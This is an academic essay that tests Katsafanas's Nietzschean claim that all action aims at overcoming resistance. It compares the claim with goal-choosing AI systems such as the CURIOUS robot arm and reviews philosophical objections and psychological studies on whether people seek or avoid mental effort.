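# Overcoming Resistance as the Aim of Agency: Nietzschean Constitutivism and Open-Ended Learning in AI

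## Constitutive aims and machines that choose their own goals

Constitutivism is the view in moral philosophy that some reasons or norms bind every agent because of what it is to act. Its defenders look for a feature that all actions share and try to derive from it claims about what people have reason to do. Paul Katsafanas, a philosopher at Boston University, takes his proposed feature from Friedrich Nietzsche. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* (2018), he holds that whenever people act, they aim to achieve some end and also to meet and overcome resistance on the way to it. This second aim, the power aim, is his reading of Nietzsche's "will to power".

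Some machine learning programs behave rather as if they aimed to overcome resistance. They set their own practice goals and favour those of intermediate difficulty, which they currently reach sometimes but not always. If a system is rewarded for picking goals it can only just reach, does it have the aim that, on Katsafanas's account, helps make something an action and its performer an agent?

No published work appears to compare Nietzschean constitutivism directly with open-ended learning in AI, and the two literatures do not discuss each other. A related Monash University thesis, Le's *Artificial Will* (2024), contrasts Nietzsche with Nick Bostrom and Reza Negarestani, two philosophers with theories of what an artificial general intelligence would be like. On the Kantian side, *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy,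 where a machine chooses the means to ends set by others, from strong autonomy, where it also sets its own goals and values. The paper connects strong autonomy with Kant's idea of self-legislation, on which an agent governs itself by a principle it gives itself.

### The aim of chess

Katsafanas uses chess to explain his central notion, the constitutive aim. Someone who plays chess must be trying to checkmate the opponent, or at least to get a draw. A person who moves the pieces according to the rules but makes no effort towards mate is not playing chess. Katsafanas allows that a player may want other things too. She may see a mate in two moves and pass it up because she is enjoying the game and wants to try a new strategy. But if she stops trying for mate altogether, she is no longer playing.

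Under the general definition, an activity has a goal as its constitutive aim if and only if (i) every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and (ii) aiming at the goal is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. Katsafanas points out in a note that (ii) implies (i), so stating both is strictly redundant. He also says that his argument relies on (i), because it needs an aim that is present in every instance, and (ii) is a way of establishing that. But (i) does not imply (ii). If every chess player in history had happened to want to impress somebody, that wish would satisfy (i), but it would have nothing to do with what makes their games chess.

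Katsafanas grants that a player who means to lose, such as a parent who lets a child win, can truly be described as playing chess. But that description leaves out something important, just as "talking" does when it describes a candidate in a job interview. The parent is playing a variant of chess, or a more complex version of it, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. Katsafanas's point is about how the activity is structured, which our habits of description do not decide.

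This reply seems right for chess, where little depends on it, but it is harder to defend for action as a whole. Someone will describe a person who acts with no interest in resistance, and the constitutivist will want to call this a modified case. Since action has no rulebook to define its plain version, as chess does, the constitutivist needs a separate argument for what that version is.

Katsafanas moves from this description to reasons with a principle he calls Success, which says that if something aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for it and generates normative reasons. Normative reasons are considerations that count in favour of an action. The chess player has a reason to move her rook if that brings checkmate closer, and a reason not to if it would endanger her chances. The principle covers every aim. In a shorter overview, *Constitutivism*, Katsafanas imagines that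 Nolan aims to eat cake and Franny does not, so Nolan has, all else being equal, a reason to eat it that Franny lacks. Some philosophers resist this view because they do not want to grant that a murderer's aim gives him any reason to murder.

### From chess to action

Only people who are playing chess have a reason to protect the queen. Ferrero (2009) makes a stronger claim in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, that the rules of chess bind only those who have a good enough reason to play. Anyone bored with the game can stop playing, and its reasons then no longer apply to them.

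Ferrero gives two reasons for thinking that agency differs from pursuits such as chess. The first is its reach, since playing chess, holding a job and keeping a promise are all ways of acting, and so is taking up or dropping any of these pursuits. He calls the second closure. A person can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but asking whether it is worth being an agent involves weighing reasons, which is already an exercise of agency. Agency can lapse in sleep and end in death, and Ferrero accepts that someone could deliberately end her own, but she is still an agent while she deliberates about it.

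If action has a constitutive aim, then Success implies that everyone who acts has a reason to fulfil it, whatever else they want. This would be an important result in moral philosophy, as an example from Katsafanas shows. Allen has many motives for murdering his uncle (an inheritance, old slights) and none against it, because he is a sociopath who expects to get away with it. Most of us want to say that he has a reason not to kill his uncle. Internalists, who hold that reasons depend on a person's motives, have trouble saying so. Externalists, who deny this, can say it easily, but they must explain what such a reason is and how it could move a man like Allen. Constitutivists tie reasons to an aim, as internalists do, but choose an aim that everyone who acts must have.

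Reasons of this kind would be universal, but Katsafanas is clear that other reasons could outweigh them, and that in principle they might be weak enough to be outweighed every time. David Enoch has also questioned whether they are universal, since someone might be content to be something that closely resembles an agent but lacks the aim.

It is also difficult to identify an aim that all actions share. Brushing one's teeth, robbing a convenience store and flying to Chicago have no obvious aim in common. Constitutivists have to start from some account of what action is, and Katsafanas warns against an account that already assumes the result. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, we can "derive" a reason to stop at red lights, but we have learned nothing. The same warning applies to machines. If we defined agency as seeking difficulty, any program that seeks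 difficulty would trivially count as an agent.

Constitutivist theories come in two main forms. Aim-based versions, which Katsafanas calls Humean, start from a goal present in every action and use Success, or something close to it, to derive reasons from that goal. David Velleman, for example, argues that people who act always aim at understanding what they are doing, and so have reason to do what makes sense to them. Principle-based versions, which Katsafanas calls Kantian, start from a rule that one must be committed to in order to act. Christine Korsgaard argues that this rule is Kant's Categorical Imperative, because only that principle fully unifies a person as the author of what she does. Kantians distrust aims because they regard them as external to the will, and think that a person who acts on an aim alone does not govern herself. A principle also already has normative content, so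 Korsgaard does not need Success.

Katsafanas's own theory is aim-based and has two aims. One is power, and the other is agential activity, which is the aim of approving of one's action in a way that would persist if one learned what motivated it. Singh observes in *What's in an Aim?* that Velleman and Katsafanas both tend to think of constitutive aims as goals or ends. This makes the aim-based form easier to compare with a machine, because AI researchers have a working definition of a goal.

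### A robot arm that picks its own practice

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2018) presents a system small enough to describe in full. A simulated robot arm faces two cubes on a table and can practise four kinds of task: reaching a point with its gripper, pushing a cube to a spot on the table, picking a cube up and placing it somewhere in space, and stacking one cube on the other.

The arm learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a number called the reward. A function computes the reward from what has just happened. In this system, the reward is 0 when the current goal is met and −1 when it is not. The policy takes in the current situation and chooses the gripper's next movement. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

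The simplest kind of reinforcement learning has one reward function and so, in effect, one task. Goal-conditioned learning gives the policy a goal as an additional input. With the cubes in the same position, the policy produces one movement if the goal is "push" and another if it is "stack". The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal in this setting as a compact description of the target paired with a function that measures progress towards it.

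Usually an engineer supplies the goals, or the program draws them at random. The arm instead has a goal sampler, which selects the next goal based on learning progress, the recent change in how well the system performs on a task. The system tests itself in about one attempt in ten and records its successes and failures for each kind of task. The sampler then mostly favours the kinds of task where the success rate has been changing. If the arm always succeeds at reaching, never succeeds at stacking, and has begun to succeed at pushing, it mostly practises pushing. A falling success rate counts as well as a rising one, so the arm returns to a skill that starts to slip. The sampler still picks some goals at random, which lets the system find out whether stacking has become possible.

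Reward for reaching the goal trains the policy, which gets no reward for the goal's difficulty. Learning progress guides the sampler, which treats it as the value of practising one kind of task over another, and it also guides which past experience the system trains on. The phrase "a system rewarded for choosing hard goals" is therefore imprecise here, and anyone who attributes an aim to the arm will have to say which part of the system has it. Colas and colleagues also ran a version that picked among the kinds of task at random, with the same sort of policy and goals but no preference for learning progress.

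An autotelic agent, from the Greek for "self" and "end", is an AI system that generates its own goals and learns to reach them. Researchers call the motivation of such systems intrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this word a modest technical sense, in which an intrinsic reward is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about its environment. The survey by Colas and colleagues also uses "autotelic" broadly, for any design in which the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers fixed the range of goals and the test for success, as they did for the arm.

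A system can even become autotelic just by being described differently. The survey's example is Agent57, a program that, at the start of each training episode, sets how much weight to give to two kinds of reward. Its makers described this mechanism as separate from the agent. The survey counts the mechanism as part of the agent and treats the weighting as a goal, which makes Agent57 autotelic without a change to its code. This is harmless as a way of sorting research, but more of a problem if one wants to know whether a machine has an aim of its own.

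The word "agent" also has no fixed meaning. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as any computable program, whereas Ferrero means something that can shape its conduct in response to reasons and take part in asking for and giving them. The fact that engineers call the robot arm an agent therefore doesn't show that it is one in Ferrero's sense.

Choosing one's own goals does not by itself produce a preference for hard ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model propose its own tasks and carry them out over many runs. Without a user, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test for square numbers, all stock exercises from its training data. The researchers note that such models had not been trained to choose tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy.

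### Open-endedness

Designers of these systems often want them to keep producing new skills or inventions, a property usually called open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) formally defined it in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. In their definition, a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, texts or successive versions of a policy, while an observer watches and tries to predict what will come next. The system is open-ended for that observer if and only if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

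Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to an earlier time t, and E is the average over chance outcomes.

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later T there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stopped learning at any moment, artifacts that are harder to predict would always lie ahead.
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. The longer the observer has watched, the better the prediction.

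Two imaginary televisions illustrate why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. One shows pure static. The observer soon learns that it is static, and after that nothing is new. The other jumps every so often to a channel picked at random. It may keep surprising the observer, but there is nothing to learn because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse might understand none of the designs, however new they were to it, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them.

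Real systems tend to run out of novelty. AdA, an agent that trains in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants and prioritizes those with the most learning potential, produces little that is new after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended.

Open-endedness in this sense depends on what a system produces and how that appears to an observer. The definition does not mention aims, and Hughes and colleagues intend it to cover biological evolution, which has none. So a system could be open-ended without having the power aim. An agent could also have the power aim without being open-ended. For example, a climber who returns every summer to the same punishing rock face is looking for resistance, but after a few years an observer would see nothing new.

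## Katsafanas's argument that every action aims at overcoming resistance

Katsafanas uses "will to power" to mean something broader than the wish to dominate other people that the phrase suggests. He builds on a reading by the Nietzsche scholar Bernard Reginster, who argues in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) that power is the activity of overcoming resistance. A tyrant who crushes a revolt has power in this sense, and so does a mathematician who gets past an obstacle in a proof.

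### Reginster's reading of Nietzsche

Nietzsche wrote a great deal about power but never clearly defined it. *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence* (Krch, 2014) lists some definitions that scholars have proposed, including a sense of one's own effectiveness, growth or expansion, and imposing a new order on forces that lacked it. Reginster draws almost entirely on unpublished notes. The most important, written between late 1887 and mid-1888, attacks psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately pursue only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Nietzsche argues there that all growth is a struggle against something that resists, and that such struggle is unpleasant. Living things pursue this struggle anyway, so the wish for pleasure can't be what moves them. His example is the trees in a jungle, which fight each other for power, not happiness.

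According to Reginster, the note depends on an idea from Arthur Schopenhauer, the pessimist philosopher who was a major influence on Nietzsche. Schopenhauer held that people suffer when an obstacle stands between their will and its goal, and are happy when they reach the goal. Reginster's Nietzsche accepts this account of suffering, and therefore that every action contains some. But he thinks people fundamentally want to overcome the obstacle, rather than to be in the state where it is gone and the desire is satisfied. They must therefore also want there to be an obstacle. This is why Katsafanas speaks of meeting resistance as well as overcoming it. Someone who only wanted to be rid of obstacles would be content never to meet any.

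Krch thinks that Reginster has the right definition but has not proved it. A hedonist can reply, as Epicurus did, that people accept some pains because greater pleasures follow. And even if every action meets an obstacle, people might overcome obstacles only as a means to their goals. Reginster answers that power would then consist in reaching one's goals, which Schopenhauer called happiness, whereas the note contrasts power with happiness. But Nietzsche doesn't seem to have shared Schopenhauer's definition. Krch cites another note from the period, which says that pleasure accompanies success but is not the same thing, so Nietzsche could still have meant success by "power".

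The published works give better support. Krch relies on a passage in *Beyond Good and Evil* where Nietzsche writes that a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength, which Krch takes to be the same as overcoming resistance. Siemens (2018) opens *Nietzsche on Productive Resistance* with a line in which Nietzsche describes happiness as "the feeling that power grows, that a resistance is overcome" and contrasts it with contentment. So Nietzsche objected to the idea that happiness consists in having nothing left to want, not to happiness itself.

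Scholars disagree about how much of this amounts to a theory. Stern argues that Nietzsche's remarks about drives are not unified enough to yield one. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, doubts that Nietzsche meant to explain every action by a single aim. Katsafanas can accept both doubts because he cares more about whether the theory is true than about whether Nietzsche held it, but his argument then has to work without Nietzsche's authority.

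### The aim and the object of a drive

Katsafanas gives the argument at length in his book *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). Leffler (2016), in *The Foundations of Agency*, quotes his summary of it, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A drive is a motivational state that aims at its own expression and takes up particular objects only as chance occasions for it.
2. Actions that come from drives constitutively aim at encountering and overcoming resistance.
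3. All human actions come from drives.
4. So all human actions aim at encountering and overcoming resistance, and power is a constitutive aim of action.

The first premise uses "drive" in a technical sense, which Katsafanas (2013) explains in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* by comparing drives with desires. If you walk past an ice cream shop on a hot day and want ice cream, the sight of the shop has produced the desire. A habitually aggressive man instead seeks out provocation, and finds it in a driver who pulls in front of him or a cashier who seems distracted. Eating the ice cream ends the desire, but no single quarrel rids the man of his aggressive drive. Katsafanas compares this with hunger, which a meal only suspends.

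The distinction between aim and object comes from Sigmund Freud. A drive's aim is its characteristic form of activity, which stays the same. Its object is whatever the person directs that activity at, and it can change often. In the aggressive man's case, the aim is aggressive activity and the object, for the moment, is the cashier.

Some scholars read Nietzsche as treating drives like little people inside the person, each with its own plans. Katsafanas objects that this explains nothing, because it accounts for one agent by positing several more. He also thinks a drive is more than a tendency, because Nietzsche says that drives evaluate, and a tendency to forget one's keys, for instance, doesn't evaluate anything. Katsafanas proposes that a drive is a disposition that shapes what a person notices and feels, so that a certain kind of action seems warranted. An aggressive man, for example,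 sees a snub and regards a rude remark as the right response, rather than feeling a blind push towards rudeness.

People who act from a drive may therefore not know what they are ultimately after. Katsafanas takes this point from Schopenhauer, who thought that a lover pursues a particular woman because he believes she will make him boundlessly happy, when his reproductive drive has given him that belief. The aim of power may be hidden in the same way. Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, explains that on Katsafanas's view agents need not aim at power consciously, and that the drives behind their actions also have this aim. Sincere reports of wanting no difficulty at all therefore don't refute the theory, but the theory is also harder to test.

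Schopenhauer's lover differs from the aggressive man because the reproductive drive, as Schopenhauer describes it, aims at a result that can be achieved, namely a child. Katsafanas's claim that no object completes a drive is true only if drives aim at an activity instead.

### From new objects to new resistances

Suppose that a painter has a creative drive. The drive aims at creative activity, and as Robertson explains, such a drive is satisfied only while the activity is going on. So when she finishes a picture she looks for another to paint, whereas she could stop if she wanted only a finished picture. Katsafanas holds that this continual search for new objects is part of acting from a drive. He adds that in seeking new objects we seek new resistances, which brings him to the second premise. The painter aims at continually overcoming resistance rather than at any definite state. Katsafanas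 uses his own work as an example. He aims both to write his chapter and to write it in a way that creates difficulties for him to overcome, which he admits is counterintuitive at first.

Katsafanas, as quoted by Robertson, calls the will to power "a description of the form that all drive-motivated actions take", rather than a further drive alongside hunger and sex. A separate drive for power could compete with the others, and a person might lack it. Because the will to power is a form, it has no activity of its own. People overcome resistance only by doing something else that presents it, such as painting, climbing or arguing.

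For the same reason, Katsafanas claims only that people who act aim at resistance related to what they are doing, not at difficulty of every kind. A squash player may want a good opponent without wanting a broken racket. If people wanted every kind of difficulty, Robertson remarks, we might chop off our limbs to make everyday tasks more challenging. The resistance should also be of a suitable level, typically a challenge that the agent thinks she can meet. This does not obviously follow from the argument about drives, which gives a reason to expect new resistances but not resistances of any particular size. The preference for a suitable level seems to rest more on psychological studies of what people find satisfying.

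An action can also fulfil the aim of power to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how great the resistance is and how hard the agent works against it. Katsafanas can therefore say that even very easy actions have the aim, though they fulfil it only slightly. Power is less like checkmate, which a player either achieves or doesn't, than like earning money, since one can always earn more or less. Silk takes the money example from the book in a review also titled *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*.

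Katsafanas explains what a constitutive aim is more exactly than he explains what counts as overcoming resistance. Leffler therefore supplies a working definition, on which an agent has power over something to the degree that she intentionally succeeds in understanding it, using it or becoming able to use it. Someone who learns to play the guitar gains power over guitar playing, and can gain more by practising. On this definition, the resistance is whatever the agent has not yet mastered.

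Huddleston's best-known example is an objection to the second premise. A plane may have to pass through clouds to reach its destination, but its pilot isn't aiming at the clouds. Resistance could likewise be something people have to go through to get what they want, either a precondition of action or a by-product of it. Huddleston also compares resistance with energy. Probably every action uses energy, but we would not conclude that people act in order to use it.

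Huddleston also gives examples from his ordinary day. He is very short-sighted, so he leaves his glasses in the same place every night to avoid hunting for them in the morning. He doesn't hope that the coffee machine will be broken so that he can have the challenge of mending it. He reads *The Guardian* because it presents the news intelligently, not because it takes more effort than a tabloid. But at the gym he turns up the resistance on the rowing machine, and at squash he wants an opponent of about his own level or better. So he accepts that people sometimes want resistance as well as the goal, and he finds this a valuable observation of Nietzsche's, but he denies that it holds for action in general.

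These cases suggest a rough test of whether someone aims at resistance: remove it and see whether the person minds. The squash player loses part of what he came for if his opponent stops trying, while the man who finds his glasses at once loses nothing. Katsafanas could reply that people are often mistaken about their aims, so not minding proves little. But he would then need another way to tell the resistance someone aims at from the resistance she merely puts up with. Huddleston complains that it is hard to see how anyone could settle this, since the supposed aim is not a conscious one like the aim of buying milk.

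The argument depends most on this step, from new objects to new resistances, because it is the only place where resistance comes in. Without it, the facts about drives show at most that people want to go on being active in certain ways. Hunger, Katsafanas's own model of a constant drive, illustrates the difficulty. A hungry man will want another meal tomorrow, but he may be just as happy with one that is already on the table as with one he had to catch. In the book, Katsafanas says that people like to vary what they eat and that variety brings more resistance. That may be true for an adventurous cook, but someone choosing from a long menu gets variety with hardly any resistance.

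If the third premise is false, and some actions do not come from drives, Katsafanas would lose the claim about *every* action but still have an interesting account of many of them. If the second premise is false, even actions that do come from drives may not aim at power.

### Whether all actions come from drives

Leffler concentrates on the third premise. He argues that either all actions come from drives or power is not a constitutive aim, because a constitutive aim must be present in every action. A single kind of action that does not come from a drive would therefore defeat the argument.

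Leffler objects that we should not posit drives where desires already explain what happens. Almost everyone in the debate, including Katsafanas, accepts that desires move people to act at least some of the time. Leffler asks whether there is really a drive that takes academic writing as its object, or whether someone who writes a philosophy paper simply wants to write it. His other examples are his desire to watch Tottenham Hotspur play football and an imagined desire to contemplate the eternal ideas that comes just from having the concepts and a tendency to romanticise philosophy.

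Katsafanas answers that drives generate desires, so an action we explain by a desire has a drive further back in its history. Leffler replies that Katsafanas gives no argument that this is true of *all* desires. That seems fair, but the appeal to economy is weaker than it looks, because Leffler himself explains the desire to watch football by the person's circumstances "plus some disposition to generate desires". A lasting disposition that generates desires is a good part of what Katsafanas means by a drive. The two then disagree less about whether such dispositions exist than about whether they aim at an activity and whether one lies behind every action.

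Katsafanas's own examples are a problem for his argument. In the paper on Nietzsche's psychology, he wants to show that some desires, unlike drives, respond to events outside us. He imagines a walker in a forest who sees a shape lurching out of the trees and wants to get away. He also quotes Freud, who uses flight to make the same contrast, because a single suitable movement can dispose of whatever prompted it. But running away is surely an action, and the walker wants to be safe, not to go on fleeing. Katsafanas could trace her flight to a drive, perhaps one for self-preservation. He would then have to explain why a person with that drive would keep looking for new objects, in this case new dangers to escape from.

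As more general support, he follows Nietzsche in holding that no state we reach gives lasting satisfaction, and that creative people value making things more than the finished work. He also cites studies suggesting that people are most satisfied by challenges that are neither too easy nor beyond their abilities. Leffler answers that this would show only that *some* processes satisfy people, which leaves room for actions of other kinds. Even a person who enjoys a long struggle may just have a desire that is hard to satisfy. The point about lasting satisfaction has a similar limit. A man who finishes repairing his roof may soon want something else, but it doesn't follow that he wanted the repair to be difficult.

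### The sitcom and the pen

Katsafanas anticipates the objection that in some actions nobody seems to want any resistance. One of his examples is a person who loafs on the couch and watches a lowbrow sitcom. He replies that there is some resistance even here, since the viewer has to pay attention to the programme, hold herself up on the couch and resist the temptation to do other things. He adds that loafing is slightly more demanding than sleeping, which is not an action.

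Silk changes the case to make this harder to maintain. The viewer might be lying down with her head at a perfect angle to the screen, content to let her eyes close or her thoughts wander. Silk thinks that even if some trace of resistance remains, it seems wrong to say that she aims to overcome it. Leffler makes a similar point about the sitcom and about a casual chat with a friend, where any resistance is at best an annoying distraction. He observes that a shelf also holds a book up against a force. The presence of resistance therefore doesn't show that anyone or anything is aiming at it.

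Huddleston's example is someone sitting on a porch with a glass of iced tea, enjoying the spring sunshine. About the only resistance she meets is having to avoid dropping the glass. He thinks it implausible that she is aiming at power, whether or not one defines power as overcoming resistance.

Katsafanas's reply about the sitcom addresses the objection that the viewer meets no resistance, but not the objection that she meets a little and doesn't care about it. The reply also fits badly with his claim that people look for a suitable level of resistance, since it is hard to imagine anyone choosing a sitcom because holding oneself up on a couch is the right sort of challenge. Robertson says that Katsafanas sets the standard so low that any intentional activity meets it. This makes the universal claim easier to defend, but the claim then explains very little about what the person on the couch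 is doing.

The other reply is that when a small action doesn't seem to aim at resistance, we can look for a larger action that it is part of and that does. Moving a pen across a page presents no interesting difficulty, but people usually do it as part of something larger, such as writing a paper, and many people who write papers want intellectual challenges. According to Leffler, Katsafanas counts one action as part of a larger one if and only if the two have a common causal history.

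Silk points out that this assumes what he calls the aims transfer principle: if an action aims at power, so does every part of it. He then applies the principle to the largest action there is, living one's life. Plausibly, everybody must aim at overcoming some resistance in the course of a life. The principle then implies that every action of every person aims at power, including the actions of the viewer on the couch. This would make the thesis trivial, because we would have shown that action has a constitutive aim without looking at any particular action.

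Silk's objection is even more damaging if we apply the principle to other aims. Everyone presumably aims to rest at some point in life, so the same reasoning would make rest an aim of every action, including running a marathon. The principle also gives odd results on a smaller scale. Someone who looks forward to a hard game of squash may drive to the court by the easiest route, and she doesn't want heavy traffic just because the drive is part of her squash evening.

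Katsafanas could limit the principle by holding that an action inherits an aim only if it contributes to the larger action in the right way, as moving the pen contributes to working out a difficult argument. That would avoid the trivial result but leave some small actions uncovered, since the drive to the court and the search for one's glasses contribute to larger projects without adding to the challenge. Huddleston considers a version of this defence in which coffee and relaxation make a person more powerful on other occasions. He grants that we may describe them this way, but doubts that this power consists in overcoming resistance, since it could equally be an improvement in the person's capacities. He also thinks that the more remote the connection, the less likely it is that the larger aim makes the sip of coffee an action.

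### What actions share and what makes them actions

Huddleston argues that even if every premise is true and all human actions aim at overcoming resistance, power might still not be a *constitutive* aim. Under Katsafanas's definition, every action must have the aim, which Huddleston calls Commonality, and having the aim must be part of what makes something an action, which he calls Constitution. Power would meet the first condition but might fail the second.

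The gap between the two conditions appears in Katsafanas's summary of his argument. The second premise concerns what makes something a drive-motivated action, and the third says that all human actions are drive-motivated. Similarly, if all the members of a club happen to be surgeons, operating on people is part of what makes them surgeons but not part of what makes them members. To reach his conclusion, Katsafanas would need the stronger premise that coming from a drive is part of what makes something an action.

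Huddleston doubts that we need anything so strong, and sketches a simpler account that he calls Action-Minimalism. It defines action as purposive behaviour aimed at some goal that guides the agent and that she represents to herself on some level. He offers this as a first attempt and tests it on clear cases. Cats and dogs can act, but a cloud doesn't act when it rains, and neither does a massage chair, a plant drawn towards the sun or a person who falls down the stairs. The account requires every action to have some goal, but not the same further goal.

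Huddleston then asks us to imagine creatures that represent and pursue goals, and let those goals guide their behaviour, but have no interest in resistance. A defender of the power aim must say either that these creatures don't really act or that they are impossible, and Huddleston finds both answers very implausible. Katsafanas grants in the book that human beings might have evolved without drives, in which case different norms would have applied to them. This concession is hard to reconcile with the claim that aiming at power is part of what it is to act, and would fit better with a claim about what human action is like.

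One could try to avoid the problem by defining "action" as behaviour that has the power aim. But people could then ask why they should care about acting in this technical sense, which is Enoch's challenge. Katsafanas has replied to Huddleston in *Response to Bernard Reginster, Jorah Dannenberg, and Andrew Huddleston* (2016).

How much Katsafanas needs Constitution depends on what he wants to derive from it. Commonality alone is enough for his step from aims to reasons, and would give every human a reason to seek and overcome resistance. But those reasons would come from human psychology, not from the nature of action, so they might not apply to other kinds of agents.

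If Katsafanas is right about Constitution, a machine without the power aim doesn't act, however well it pursues its goals. On Huddleston's account, a machine might act without any preference for difficulty, if it really represented a goal to itself and that goal guided what it did. Huddleston doesn't say whether any machine meets this condition, and he lists complex computers among the borderline cases.

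## Evidence on whether people seek or avoid difficulty

Katsafanas's book draws on recent empirical work on human motivation. His theory needs this support because his argument about drives leaves it uncertain whether people want resistance or only put up with it, and gives no reason to expect them to want an amount they can overcome. Psychologists have studied both questions, though not to test his theory. Their results seem to conflict, partly because "people like a challenge" can mean several things.

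A woman who does a crossword every evening might like effort, hard-won success or improvement. If she likes effort, she enjoys thinking hard, even on evenings when she gets nowhere. If she likes hard-won success, she wants to finish, and finishing a hard puzzle pleases her more than finishing an easy one. If she likes improvement, she will lose interest once she stops getting better, even if the puzzles are still hard.

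The power aim is closest to liking hard-won success, since it is an aim both to meet resistance and to overcome it. But it also requires wanting the resistance. A man who walks home through a blizzard may be proud of it without having wanted the blizzard. The power aim doesn't require improvement, since a climber can satisfy it by climbing the same rock face every summer.

### Choosing between an easy task and a harder one

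In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work", which says that an animal gradually learns to take the less laborious of two courses of action that bring the same reward. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tests whether this holds for thinking. Its method suits Katsafanas's claim because it varies the resistance while keeping the goal the same.

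In the first experiment, 43 people chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The question nearly always stayed the same from card to card in one deck but changed nine times in ten in the other, which takes more concentration. The researchers didn't mention this difference. On average, participants took the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the other.

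The participants weren't trying to leave early, because the researchers had told them the session would last an hour whatever they did. They also don't seem to have been avoiding mistakes, since the fourteen people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time.

The result held for other tasks. When sixteen people checked subtraction sums, 73% of the time they chose sums that didn't require carrying a digit, and none of them reliably preferred the harder ones. In the early experiments, a few participants had seemed to like the demanding option. Such strong preferences disappeared when the researchers kept changing the look and position of the options, so these participants had probably liked a colour or a side of the screen. In another experiment, players had to fill or clear a board, and sudden changes sometimes made it quicker to switch to the opposite goal. They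 often stuck with the slower plan, apparently to avoid the mental work of switching.

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* reports an experiment using a memory task with harder and easier versions. Participants gave up substantial rewards to avoid mental effort, and they gave up more as the task became harder.

These results fit poorly with Katsafanas's view. If everyone who acts wants some resistance as well as the goal, then people who can reach the same goal with more or less resistance should tend to choose more, at least while the task is easy. Both decks were easy, with participants making errors on 1.7% of the cards from one and 2.6% from the other. Saying that people are unaware of the aim doesn't help much, because twelve participants who denied noticing any difference between the decks still chose the easier one 71% of the time.

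A better reply is that changing the question was the wrong kind of resistance, a nuisance that adds nothing to the game, like the squash player's broken racket. This is plausible for the decks but not for the sums, because carrying digits is a large part of what makes subtraction hard. Katsafanas could also point out that the participants probably didn't care about subtraction and had come for course credit or a small payment. Keen chess players might well choose differently, but his thesis covers every action, including those done for course credit.

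### How effort feels

People's choices alone don't establish how effort feels to them. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people carried out 358 different tasks, from computer exercises to flight simulation and surgery. After each task, participants filled in the same questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which includes one item on how hard they had to work to reach their level of performance and another on how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they were. Both items use a scale of about a hundred points.

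For each extra point of effort, the average rating of negative feeling rose by 0.85 points. David and colleagues looked for circumstances that might weaken the link, such as experience with the task, feedback or freedom to decide how to do it. Of the 15 factors they examined, only the continent made a difference, with a weaker but still clear link in studies from Asia. They conclude that mental effort is inherently unpleasant, and that people who enjoy chess enjoy it for its rewards, despite the effort.

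This finding counts against the idea that people like effort, but it is less of a problem for the power aim, because Nietzsche, as Reginster reads him, already holds that struggle is unpleasant and that people want it anyway. David and colleagues could agree with him about everything a chess player feels during a hard game. They would disagree about whether she wants the game to be hard, which a questionnaire about effort and annoyance doesn't measure.

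The conclusion about effort is also open to dispute. Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, argue that the questionnaire's effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely someone is thinking. They add that the 358 tasks may not have included thinking that people do on their own initiative, where theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with *less* negative feeling. David and colleagues acknowledge that they compared group averages, so they can't say that a given person feels worse when she tries harder. They also acknowledge that most studies paid a fixed amount or nothing, so people with demanding tasks may have been annoyed at working harder for the same reward.

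If Grund and colleagues are right about the effort item, the result becomes more relevant to Katsafanas, because difficulty is closer to resistance than effort is. But their point about initiative supports his view, since he is mainly thinking of people pursuing their own projects. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* gives the point about initiative some support. It found that the effort a task required was associated with negative feelings, while the effort people chose to give was associated with positive ones.

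Effort and discomfort can also change separately within a single task. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both while doing a demanding memory task. Changes in the two ratings correlated moderately (0.46). Discomfort predicted whether participants were willing to do the task again, but effort did not.

### Hard-won success

The evidence that Katsafanas relies on mostly concerns challenges that people can meet. The best-known research of this kind is Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's work on flow, the state of being absorbed in a demanding activity that one has the skill to do. Much of it uses experience sampling, in which participants carry a device that signals at unpredictable moments and then note what they are doing, how challenging it is, how skilled they are at it and how they feel. Csikszentmihalyi at first expected flow whenever challenge and skill were balanced. A later version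 of the theory requires both to be above the person's own average, because they are also balanced when someone does an easy task that takes no skill, and that person is more likely to be bored.

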